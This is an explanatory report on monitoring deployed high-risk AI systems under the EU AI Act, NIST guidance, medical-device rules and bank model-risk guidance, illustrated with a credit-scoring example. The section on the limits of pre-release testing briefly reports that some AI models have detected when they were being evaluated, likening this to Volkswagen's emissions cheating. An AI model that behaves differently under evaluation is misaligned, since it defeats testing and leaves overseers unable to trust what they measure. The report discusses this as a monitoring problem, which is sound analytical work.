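# Monitoring high-risk AI systems after deployment: legal duties, methods and their limits

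## What post-deployment monitoring is and who takes part

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system once it is in use. For example, a hospital might count each month how many tumours its scan-reading software missed, or an outside researcher might send made-up CVs to a company's hiring tool to see which ones it rejects. Developers have long tested AI systems before release, and lawmakers increasingly want the systems monitored afterwards too, at least where they help to decide who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes many such systems as high-risk and applies its strictest product rules to them.

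The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a working definition of post-deployment monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. The definition covers measurements of the system and the components it directly interacts with, but not of the wider world, such as how many firms adopt AI or how it affects the economy. Even a single check by an outsider counts, as long as the system is live.

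For example, a bank might buy a credit-scoring system from a software company and run 20,000 loan applications through it each month, 10,000 from each of two groups, A and B (such as women and men). The system scores each applicant, and the bank lends to those who score above a cut-off.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Before selling its system, the software company compared the system's scores for several years of old loans with the ground truth (the real outcome, here whether the borrower repaid). It found that the scores predicted repayment well. That result can be correct and still mislead the bank in several ways.

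The bank's applicants may not resemble the borrowers in the test. If the old loans went mostly to salaried people in large cities and the bank serves a region of seasonal workers, the test measured performance on a different kind of customer. The bank's own data systems can also cause errors. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that a model usually sits inside a longer chain of data collection, software and human decisions, and that failures can start anywhere along it. If the bank's web form passes on monthly income where the model expects annual income, every score is wrong, and no test at the software company could have caught it.

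Conditions also change after the sale. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) separate a shift in the inputs from a shift in the relation between inputs and outputs, both of which are forms of drift. A wave of younger loan applicants would be a shift in the inputs. A rise in interest rates would change the relation, because a person with the same income and debts as last year's reliable borrower would be more likely to default. People also adapt to the system. Loan brokers learn which answers raise a score and coach their clients to give them.

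AI systems also typically give a range of outputs for the same input, according to Rao and colleagues. This applies especially to generative AI, the main concern of their report, and much less to a conventional credit score, which returns the same number for the same form every time. But suppose the provider adds a language model that reads scanned payslips. If one application in a hundred would get a different decision on a second reading, the loans of 200 people a month would depend on chance, and a test that ran each case once would not have revealed it.

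Better testing would help with some of these problems. Shen and colleagues recommend using several independent, external datasets with plenty of hard cases, which would probably have exposed the problem with seasonal workers. But testing can do little about a change in interest rates two years later, and it doesn't help if the product behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions check. Vadlamani and colleagues cite that scandal as a warning about benchmarks, and Rao and colleagues report that some AI models have detected when they were being evaluated.

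### The parties and what each can see

The AI Act names and defines the parties, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions. The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In the example, this is the software company. It knows the training data, the model and the test results, but it may not know how the system performs in use. Unless it runs the scoring on its own servers or the bank sends data back, it doesn't see the applications or decisions, or learn who repaid. Yet the Act makes the provider responsible for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs correcting.

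The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It holds most of the data that the provider lacks: every application, every score, its own decision and, a year or two later, the repayment record. That record covers only the people to whom the bank lent, so the bank cannot use it to find out which applicants the system wrongly refused. The bank also cannot normally inspect the model it bought, and if the model runs on the provider's servers, the bank may have no way to tell that the provider has replaced it. A deployer must keep the system's automatic logs only to the extent that it controls them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For credit scoring, the duties on deployers start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment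 agency, recommends that public bodies buying a system demand documentation, operational data and evaluation results before it goes live, because without such terms they may lack the information to govern somebody else's product. The recommendation applies equally well to the bank.

The *affected person* is the applicant, who sees one application and one answer. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to an explanation from the deployer, covering the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. An explanation of one refusal cannot reveal a pattern across applications. For example, if the bank approves 6,000 of the 10,000 applications from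 group A and 5,000 of the 10,000 from group B, the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two rates of favourable decisions, is ten percentage points.

An *auditor* checks a system or an organisation against a stated standard. Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by the access they usually have. Internal teams have white-box access, meaning they can see the model's internals and its training process. Trusted outside firms typically get grey-box access, which covers documents, evaluation protocols and some testing under controlled conditions. Researchers, campaigners and users have black-box access, so they can only send inputs and look at outputs. This scheme fits a company that audits its own model better than it fits the bank, whose internal audit department works for the deployer and may have only black-box access to a purchased model.

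A *notified body* is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to check products against EU rules. No notified body assesses credit-scoring systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act after its July 2026 amendment, shows that providers in most of the Act's listed high-risk areas assess their own systems. Notified bodies do assess some biometric systems and some products that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

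The last participant is the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the rules after a system is sold. For a bank, this is normally its financial supervisor, under *Article 74* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The authority can demand full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. It gets the source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity and if tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This material describes how the provider built the system. To learn how the system has since treated 20,000 applicants a month, the authority has to use its general powers of investigation and ask the bank.

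Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single actor has complete visibility. In the bank's case, the provider understands the model and the bank has the data on outcomes. The supervisor has legal powers over both, but at first it has neither that understanding nor the data.

### Monitoring, audit, certification and incident reporting

At one of NIST's workshops, a participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the question as open. Monitoring produces measurements, often a series of them, such as the bank's approval gap of four points in January, six in February and ten in March. An audit determines whether a standard is met at a given time, for example whether the March gap exceeded a limit of five points. The two overlap because an audit of a live system falls within NIST's definition of monitoring, though an audit of the bank's procedures before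 launch does not.

Whether a system passes an assessment depends heavily on the standard used. For example, US courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that the scores met another definition of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data if nobody has chosen the criterion beforehand.

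Certification is a formal statement by an assessment body that a system meets its requirements. Certificates under the AI Act for its listed high-risk areas last at most four years, according to Osborne Clarke's text, after which the provider can seek an extension based on a new assessment. The notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the system no longer complies and the provider does not correct this in time. The bank's provider has no such certificate, only its own signed declaration of conformity. With or without a certificate, the system needs a new assessment if someone substantially modifies it. Drift does not count as a modification, so the existing certificate or declaration remains valid if the borrowers change but the software does not.

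Incident reporting starts from harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last of these matters most for the bank, because unlawful discrimination could qualify. Unlike a car crash, a ten-point gap in approval rates goes unnoticed until someone calculates it, so reporting this kind of harm depends on monitoring.

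### NIST's six categories

To prepare AI 800-4, staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a set of categories from 23 papers and compared it with sets that three large language models produced from the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 participants from the NIST AI Consortium. The staff revised the categories in response, extended the literature review to 87 papers, and sorted workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers into the revised categories. The questions in the table are NIST's, and the examples apply them to the bank.

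| Category | NIST's question | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of approved borrowers who miss payments, by month of approval |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | The number of applications that time out or arrive with an empty income field |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often loan officers overrule a score, and whether they were right to |
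| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Clusters of applications naming the same invented employer |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether refused applicants who ask for an explanation receive one |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether whole districts lose access to credit once many banks buy the same system |

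Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The ten-point approval gap could go under compliance, or under large-scale impacts if it also appears at other banks.

Overall, they found that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still at an early stage. Operational and compliance monitoring took up a smaller share of both the workshop remarks and the papers, so compliance, the category closest to the new laws, is among those with the least material. Participants said more about what to look for in compliance monitoring than about how to measure it, while for functionality they said more about how to measure it. One participant wondered how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

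The report bases its finding on expert opinion and published work, and does not test any monitoring method. Its workshop quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The report is mainly about generative AI, and it mentions that software teams already have automated tools for monitoring traditional machine-learning systems, which would include many credit scores. "Nascent" may therefore understate how developed monitoring is for those systems. Shen and colleagues judged in 2023 that monitoring is relatively easy to set up once someone has chosen a metric. Better dashboards would not remove two problems they identified: the chosen metrics can miss unforeseen consequences, and an adversary may game them.

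### Three tests for any method

There is no agreed set of validated methods, so a bank or a regulator has to judge each proposal on its merits. Three properties matter most.

*Security* concerns what a particular party could get away with if it lied or cut corners, and under what assumptions. Suppose the bank sends its supervisor a commitment every night, a short cryptographic value that fixes the day's decision records without revealing them. If the cryptography is sound, the bank cannot later alter a record unnoticed, because the file would no longer match the value the supervisor holds. The commitment passes only for this narrow claim, since the bank could still enter a false record before sending it. A monthly email in which the provider states that the approval gap is two points fails, because a dishonest provider could state any number.

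*Generality* is the range of system types, requirements and sectors to which a method applies without redesign. Comparing approval rates between groups is a general method because it needs only the decisions and the applicants' groups. It works for a simple formula or a neural network, and for a hiring tool as readily as for a credit score. Inspecting the scoring formula to confirm that an applicant's postcode carries no weight is less general. This works while the formula is a short list of weights, but fails once the provider switches to a neural network with millions of them.

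*Independence* means that the monitor's selection, pay, access and data do not depend on the party under scrutiny. An auditor would be independent if the supervisor picked them, a levy on all banks funded their fee, the law gave them a right of access, and their repayment data came from a national credit register. An auditor hired by the provider and given 500 applications of the provider's choosing would not be independent in any of these respects, even if they were honest.

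A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. The nightly commitments are secure in a narrow sense, but the bank produces all of them. A journalist who submits invented loan applications is independent of the bank, but if the bank or its provider can recognise the fake applications, it can treat them better than real ones.

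## What AI laws require after a system is deployed

The EU AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems between companies and the state. The provider builds in logging and collects performance data, the deployer monitors the system in daily use, and a national authority can step in when something goes wrong. Suppose the software company puts its credit-scoring system on the market in January 2028, a month after the Act's rules for such systems start to apply, and the bank begins using it that spring. The Act's duties then apply to the two companies in turn, as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

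### Logging

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, according to *Article 12*, a page in the annotated copy of the Act published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, events that support the provider's post-market monitoring, and events the deployer needs for its own monitoring.

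The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that finds a wanted person's face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a credit-scoring system decides what is relevant to log. A log with only a time, an application number and a score might comply, but nobody could use it to recalculate a disputed score without the applicant's income and debts and the version of the model.

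Both companies must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, according to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act. If a borrower defaults on a loan after 18 months, a company that kept logs for only six months would no longer have the log of the decision. The bank is less likely than most deployers to have this problem, because it must store the logs with its financial-services records, which it may have to keep for longer. The Act has no similar requirement for an employer using a hiring tool.

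### The bank's duties in use

Before first using the system, the bank must assess how the system is likely to affect fundamental rights. Most private companies are exempt from this duty, but the Act applies it to anyone who deploys a credit-scoring system. The bank describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm it could cause them, how staff will oversee it, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs. The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a questionnaire template that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, must supply. If any of this information later changes, for example because the bank starts lending to students, the bank must update it.

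The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Because the provider writes those instructions, the bank may monitor little if the provider asks for little. For example, if the instructions mention only outages, the Act's general monitoring clause gives the bank no clear reason to calculate approval rates by group.

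The bank has stronger duties in two cases. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If the bank suspends its scoring system, it has to process 20,000 applications a month some other way, so it has a strong incentive not to conclude that a risk exists.

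A bank or other financial institution meets the AI Act's monitoring obligation by complying with the internal-governance rules of EU financial law. The clause refers only to monitoring, so the Act's duties to suspend the system and report presumably still apply. What the institution measures each month will depend mainly on its sector's rules.

### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 contains the central duty. The provider must set up and document a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's product requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Where relevant, the analysis includes interaction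 with other AI systems. The provider sets this out in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

The word "actively" rules out simply waiting for complaints. Beyond that, the Act leaves nearly everything to the provider. The monitoring must be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, but the Act names no metric, sets no threshold and fixes no frequency. Consider two plans the software company might write:

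- It collects approval and default rates by group from every client bank each month, and investigates any approval gap above five percentage points.
- It sends every client bank a questionnaire once a year and analyses the answers.

If the gap were four points in January, six in February and ten in March, the monthly plan would raise an alarm in February. The questionnaire might not reveal the problem until the following year, and perhaps not even then if it had no question about groups. Yet both plans collect data actively and systematically, and the company could argue that either is proportionate. The closest thing to a threshold is the accuracy level that a provider must declare in its instructions for use, and the provider chooses that level.

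The open wording is defensible because the same article covers exam-marking software, surgical robots and credit scores, and no single metric or interval would suit all of them. A missed tumour is a different kind of failure from an unfair refusal, and some systems make a million decisions a day while others make ten. But the open wording will also make it hard for an authority to prove that a thin plan breaks the law.

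#### Getting data from the bank

Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide or that the provider may collect from other sources, so it doesn't oblige the bank to hand over its repayment records. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", which would cover a fault the bank has noticed but hardly a monthly file of outcomes. The software company therefore needs a contract to secure the data. The bank may hesitate to sign one because the records are confidential and could later be used as evidence against it.

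The amended Act allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to process data on ethnicity, religion or health in exceptional cases, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the conditions: other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose, the company must secure the sensitive data and later delete them, and no other party may receive or access them. The bank therefore could not use this permission to send the software company a list of applicants with their ethnicity. It could calculate the approval gap itself and share only the two rates, provided that these identified nobody. The amendment states that this permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

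#### The exemption for police data

The provider's duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities that deploy the system. The Act defines these as data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Article 26 also exempts them from the deployer's duty to inform. The maker of a face-recognition tool might therefore never learn that a false match led detectives to the wrong person, even though it would need to know about such errors.

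Police forces that use remote biometric identification on recorded footage must still document each use, make that record available to the authorities on request, and submit an annual report. These duties also exclude sensitive operational data. The market surveillance authority for law-enforcement systems is normally a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.

Article 72 covers nearly every kind of high-risk system. It offers little protection against dishonest providers, who could choose flattering metrics or invent the results, and the Act requires no outsider to verify a credit-scoring provider's figures. The monitoring also has little independence, because the provider designs it, carries it out and judges the outcome.

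### Correcting faults and reporting incidents

Article 20 requires a provider to act immediately once it has reason to think that its system breaches the Act. It must fix the system, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. It has to notify the authority only if the fault amounts to a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights under Article 79, and it must then also investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem. For example, a provider must notify the authority if it finds that its model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, but not if it finds only that its documentation omits a required test result, which it must still correct.

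Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives in full. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also an outer limit, which normally runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
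|---|---|
| Any serious incident without a shorter limit | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A widespread infringement, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states | 2 days |

Suppose the bank discovers on 3 March that the system has been marking down applicants from one ethnic group, and tells the provider the same day. If this is a serious incident, the provider must report it no later than 18 March. If the provider sold the same system to banks in four countries and the system discriminated in all four, the two-day limit could apply instead. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

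After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. This prevents a company from erasing evidence while repairing the fault. The authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and must immediately notify the European Commission.

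Some providers have narrower reporting duties or report to a different body. If a provider of one of the high-risk systems listed in the AI Act already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The same limit applies to medical devices. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose AI model may have to report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. Exceptions include systems that financial institutions provide.

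The 15-day reporting period starts only when one of the two companies notices the discrimination, so a provider that monitors carefully has more to report than one that does little monitoring.

### What authorities can demand

Article 74 gives the authority access to documents, datasets and source code, which mainly show how the provider built the system. Under Article 21, the authority can also make a reasoned request for evidence of how the system is used, and the provider must then hand over the automatic logs it controls. The bank must also cooperate with the authority.

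The EU's general product-safety enforcement law, Regulation 2019/1020, underpins these powers. It lets authorities inspect premises without notice and obtain product samples under a cover identity. According to Osborne Clarke's text, authorities may use both powers remotely for AI systems. A supervisor could therefore probably submit invented loan applications without revealing who sent them, and so would not have to rely on the bank's or the provider's own figures.

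Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or the bank if necessary. If the documents don't show whether discrimination occurred, the commission can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system, and the authority must do so within a reasonable time.

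Under Article 79, the authority evaluates systems that present a risk. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market.

On paper, these powers are far stronger than the monitoring duty, and an authority that uses them is independent of both companies. But the Act sets no schedule of inspections, so the bank's system could run for years without being inspected. Member states also had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that follows data and AI law, found in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that several had still not appointed all of theirs about a year later. At that time, the European Commission's list of national contact points named only eight countries,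 three of them provisionally.

### When the duties start

Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because standards were late and guidance was missing. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives the same dates.

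Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, though this has to be inferred from Article 113, which sets the timetable. Article 113 makes the whole Act apply from that date except where it names a later or earlier one. It postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the product requirements, and the duties in Articles 12, 19, 20, 21, 26 and 27. Articles 72, 73, 74 and 79 are in Chapter IX, which it does not postpone.

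For AI in regulated products, the amendment made the monitoring duties apply earlier. The original Act delayed the classification of these systems "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, a phrase broad enough to include monitoring. The new wording delays only parts of Chapter III. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly records Articles 72 and 73 as applicable to many of these products since 2 August 2026.

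In practice, Article 72 seems to bind no one today, because the rules that make a system "high-risk" do not yet apply, and neither do the requirements against which the provider is supposed to evaluate it. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that companies put on the market or into service before the Chapter III rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The most natural reading is that Article 72 formally applies but will have no practical effect on credit scoring until 2 December 2027. No provision makes this explicit, and a court could disagree.

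Article 111 can also exempt older systems permanently. If the software company had launched its system in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and never significantly changed the design, neither it nor the bank would ever owe the monitoring duties described above. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities get no permanent exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission's FAQ still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems and 31 December 2030 as the date for public authorities, but the FAQ is only explanatory, and the amended Act prevails.

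### The missing template and what fills the gap

Article 72 originally required the European Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, a binding act with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of what every plan must contain. The amendment replaced the binding act with non-binding guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. In its questions and answers on the proposal, the Commission presented the removal of a harmonised plan as a simplification that gives businesses more flexibility.

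The guidance may still be useful, since supervisors are likely to ask a company why it departed from the official template. But a company can lawfully do so, whereas a binding list would have given authorities specific requirements to enforce. Even if the Commission meets its deadline, providers of credit-scoring systems will have only three months to adapt their plans before the main duties begin.

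Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, moved faster and published a series of practical guides in December 2025. The guides are based on a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. Guide 13 covers post-market monitoring and guide 14 covers serious incidents. Providers can use them as a starting point for their own procedures, but the guides are not binding and predate the July 2026 amendment.

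The European Commission had to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident, who must do what, and how the duty fits with reporting rules in other EU laws. Consultation closed on 7 November 2025. The final version had not appeared by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so Article 73 was about to start applying without it.

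Technical standards could add more detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard the Commission has formally recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, is relevant to monitoring because the Act makes post-market monitoring part of the provider's quality management system. It went out for public comment only in October 2025, about nine months before the original start date. The standard intended for logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was also still a draft then. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that such delays were among the main reasons for the postponement.

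### Approaches outside the EU

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations monitor how a system behaves in production and maintain a monitoring plan that includes ways to collect user feedback, respond to incidents and retire the system. It applies to any AI system, so its scope is wider than the EU Act's, but a bank can legally ignore it unless a contract or another rule requires compliance. Like Article 72, it leaves metrics and thresholds to the organisation.

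South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening, and requires companies to manage risks, arrange human oversight, protect users and keep records of these measures. The government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

Colorado's 2024 AI law focused more on deployers and on a single harm, discrimination. Its original text required a deployer, such as a bank, to review each high-risk system for discrimination at least once a year and to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused it. These requirements were more specific than Article 72 about what to check for and how often, but the company still did the checking itself. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, so its original text is useful for comparison but not as a guide to current duties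 in Colorado.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The table applies to the software company and the bank. For some biometric systems and regulated products, a notified body also assesses the provider's system and documentation.

| Duty | Responsible party | Evidence required | Must an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | A system that records relevant events, described in the technical documentation | No; the provider assesses its own system |
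| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Whichever company controls them | Logs for at least six months | No; the authority may request them |
| Monitor the system in use (Article 26) | Bank | Records that satisfy financial-governance rules | Not under the AI Act |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Bank | A completed questionnaire, with updates when circumstances change | No; the authority receives the results but need not approve them |
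| Run post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | A written plan, plus the collected data and their analysis | No |
| Correct faults (Article 20) | Provider | Notices to deployers, and to the authority if there is a risk | No; the authority may investigate |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, after a warning from the bank where the bank finds the incident | A report within 2, 10 or 15 days, then an investigation and risk assessment | Partly; the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days |
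| Give authorities access (Articles 21 and 74) | Provider, with the bank's cooperation | Documentation, datasets and logs, and source code as a last resort | Only if the authority decides to look |

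## Monitoring rules for medical devices, banks and hiring tools, and how they have worked

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are too new to have a track record, so the best evidence on mandatory monitoring comes from sectors that have had it longer. Medical device makers have reported injuries and malfunctions to the US government for decades. US bank supervisors have published guidance on credit-scoring models since at least 1997, and New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023.

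### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on their devices "actively and systematically", a phrase that the AI Act's monitoring article reuses. The regulation is more specific than the AI Act about what the monitoring must produce. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer must update a safety report at least every one or two years, depending on the risk class, and make it available to the device's notified body. It must also tell the authorities about any statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents. When it corrects a safety problem in devices already in use, it sends users a field safety notice, which national regulators publish on their websites.

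The US system relies more on individual reports. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

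In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in the MAUDE database from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Most concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor with a phone app. The makers of these two products may report more diligently than others, and MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can use the reports to calculate failure rates or tell which products are worst.

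Many reports also lacked basic facts, more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The report categories could also mislead. Two reports about the glucose monitor were labelled "death", but neither contained any sign that the device had contributed. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed it as an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

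Combining countries' records helps only a little. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the field safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. They searched by product and company name and may have missed some reports, but a regulator who waited for reports would have had little warning.

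*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI, which could mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to notice.

#### Why reports miss a gradual loss of accuracy

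There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. Engineers and regulators built the reporting system around hardware such as stents and hip implants, which usually fail one at a time. A surgeon can see that a hip implant has broken, but AI errors often become visible only across many patients.

Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software has not necessarily failed, because its estimate left a 20% chance of that. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its probabilities are badly wrong. A doctor who sees only one of the healthy patients has nothing to report.

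Drift is hard to spot for the same reason. Suppose scan-reading software finds 90 of every 100 tumours when a hospital installs it, but only 80 after the hospital changes its scanners. It now misses twice as many, yet each miss looks like those accepted at the start. To notice the change, the hospital has to count all the tumours that doctors eventually confirm and work out what share the software found. Doctors may also stop using a tool that has become useless, and they have no duty to report that.

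Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to training data and conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. This would add information that incident reports leave out. It would still depend on the manufacturer, and the researchers accept that the patient population can change without the manufacturer knowing.

#### Approving changes in advance

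Since 2022, US law has also allowed predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer can describe in its application the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of the scan reader might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it finds at least 90 of 100 tumours in a fixed test. The FDA therefore reviews the pass mark before the company knows the result. However, the plan covers only changes to the software. If the hospital changes its scanners and the manufacturer does nothing, the plan alone does not reveal any loss of accuracy.

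In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics to track, where to get the data and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties. The questions were basic enough that the FDA probably had no settled method yet.

### Banks

Banks depend on models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and a bad model can lose them a lot of money. Controlling this risk is called model risk management. The main US guidance was a 2011 supervisory letter, SR 11-7, until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew the 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk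 Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

If the bank in the running example were American, it would first list the credit-scoring system in an inventory of all its models. It would then judge how much depends on the system, considering the size of the loan portfolio and what the scores are used for. A model that decides 20,000 applications a month needs much closer checks than one that forecasts demand for branch parking.

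Validation comes next, normally before first use. Validators examine whether the design, assumptions and data make sense, and compare the model's outputs with what happened. For example, if the model predicted that 50 of 1,000 borrowers would default and 80 did, the validators would ask whether it needs recalibrating or replacing. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. The same principles apply to purchased models, even if the seller keeps the code secret. The bank should still learn how the seller designed the model and what data it used, and compare the model's predictions with the bank's own repayment records.

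#### How validators can be independent inside a bank

The central safeguard in SR 26-2 is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with technical skill, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation that others act on their findings. For example, a bank's lending department might choose the credit-scoring system, while the validators report to the head of risk, earn no bonus for loan volume and can block the system's launch. Internal audit checks whether the validators did their work properly and whether the bank followed its own policies, generally without repeating the validation.

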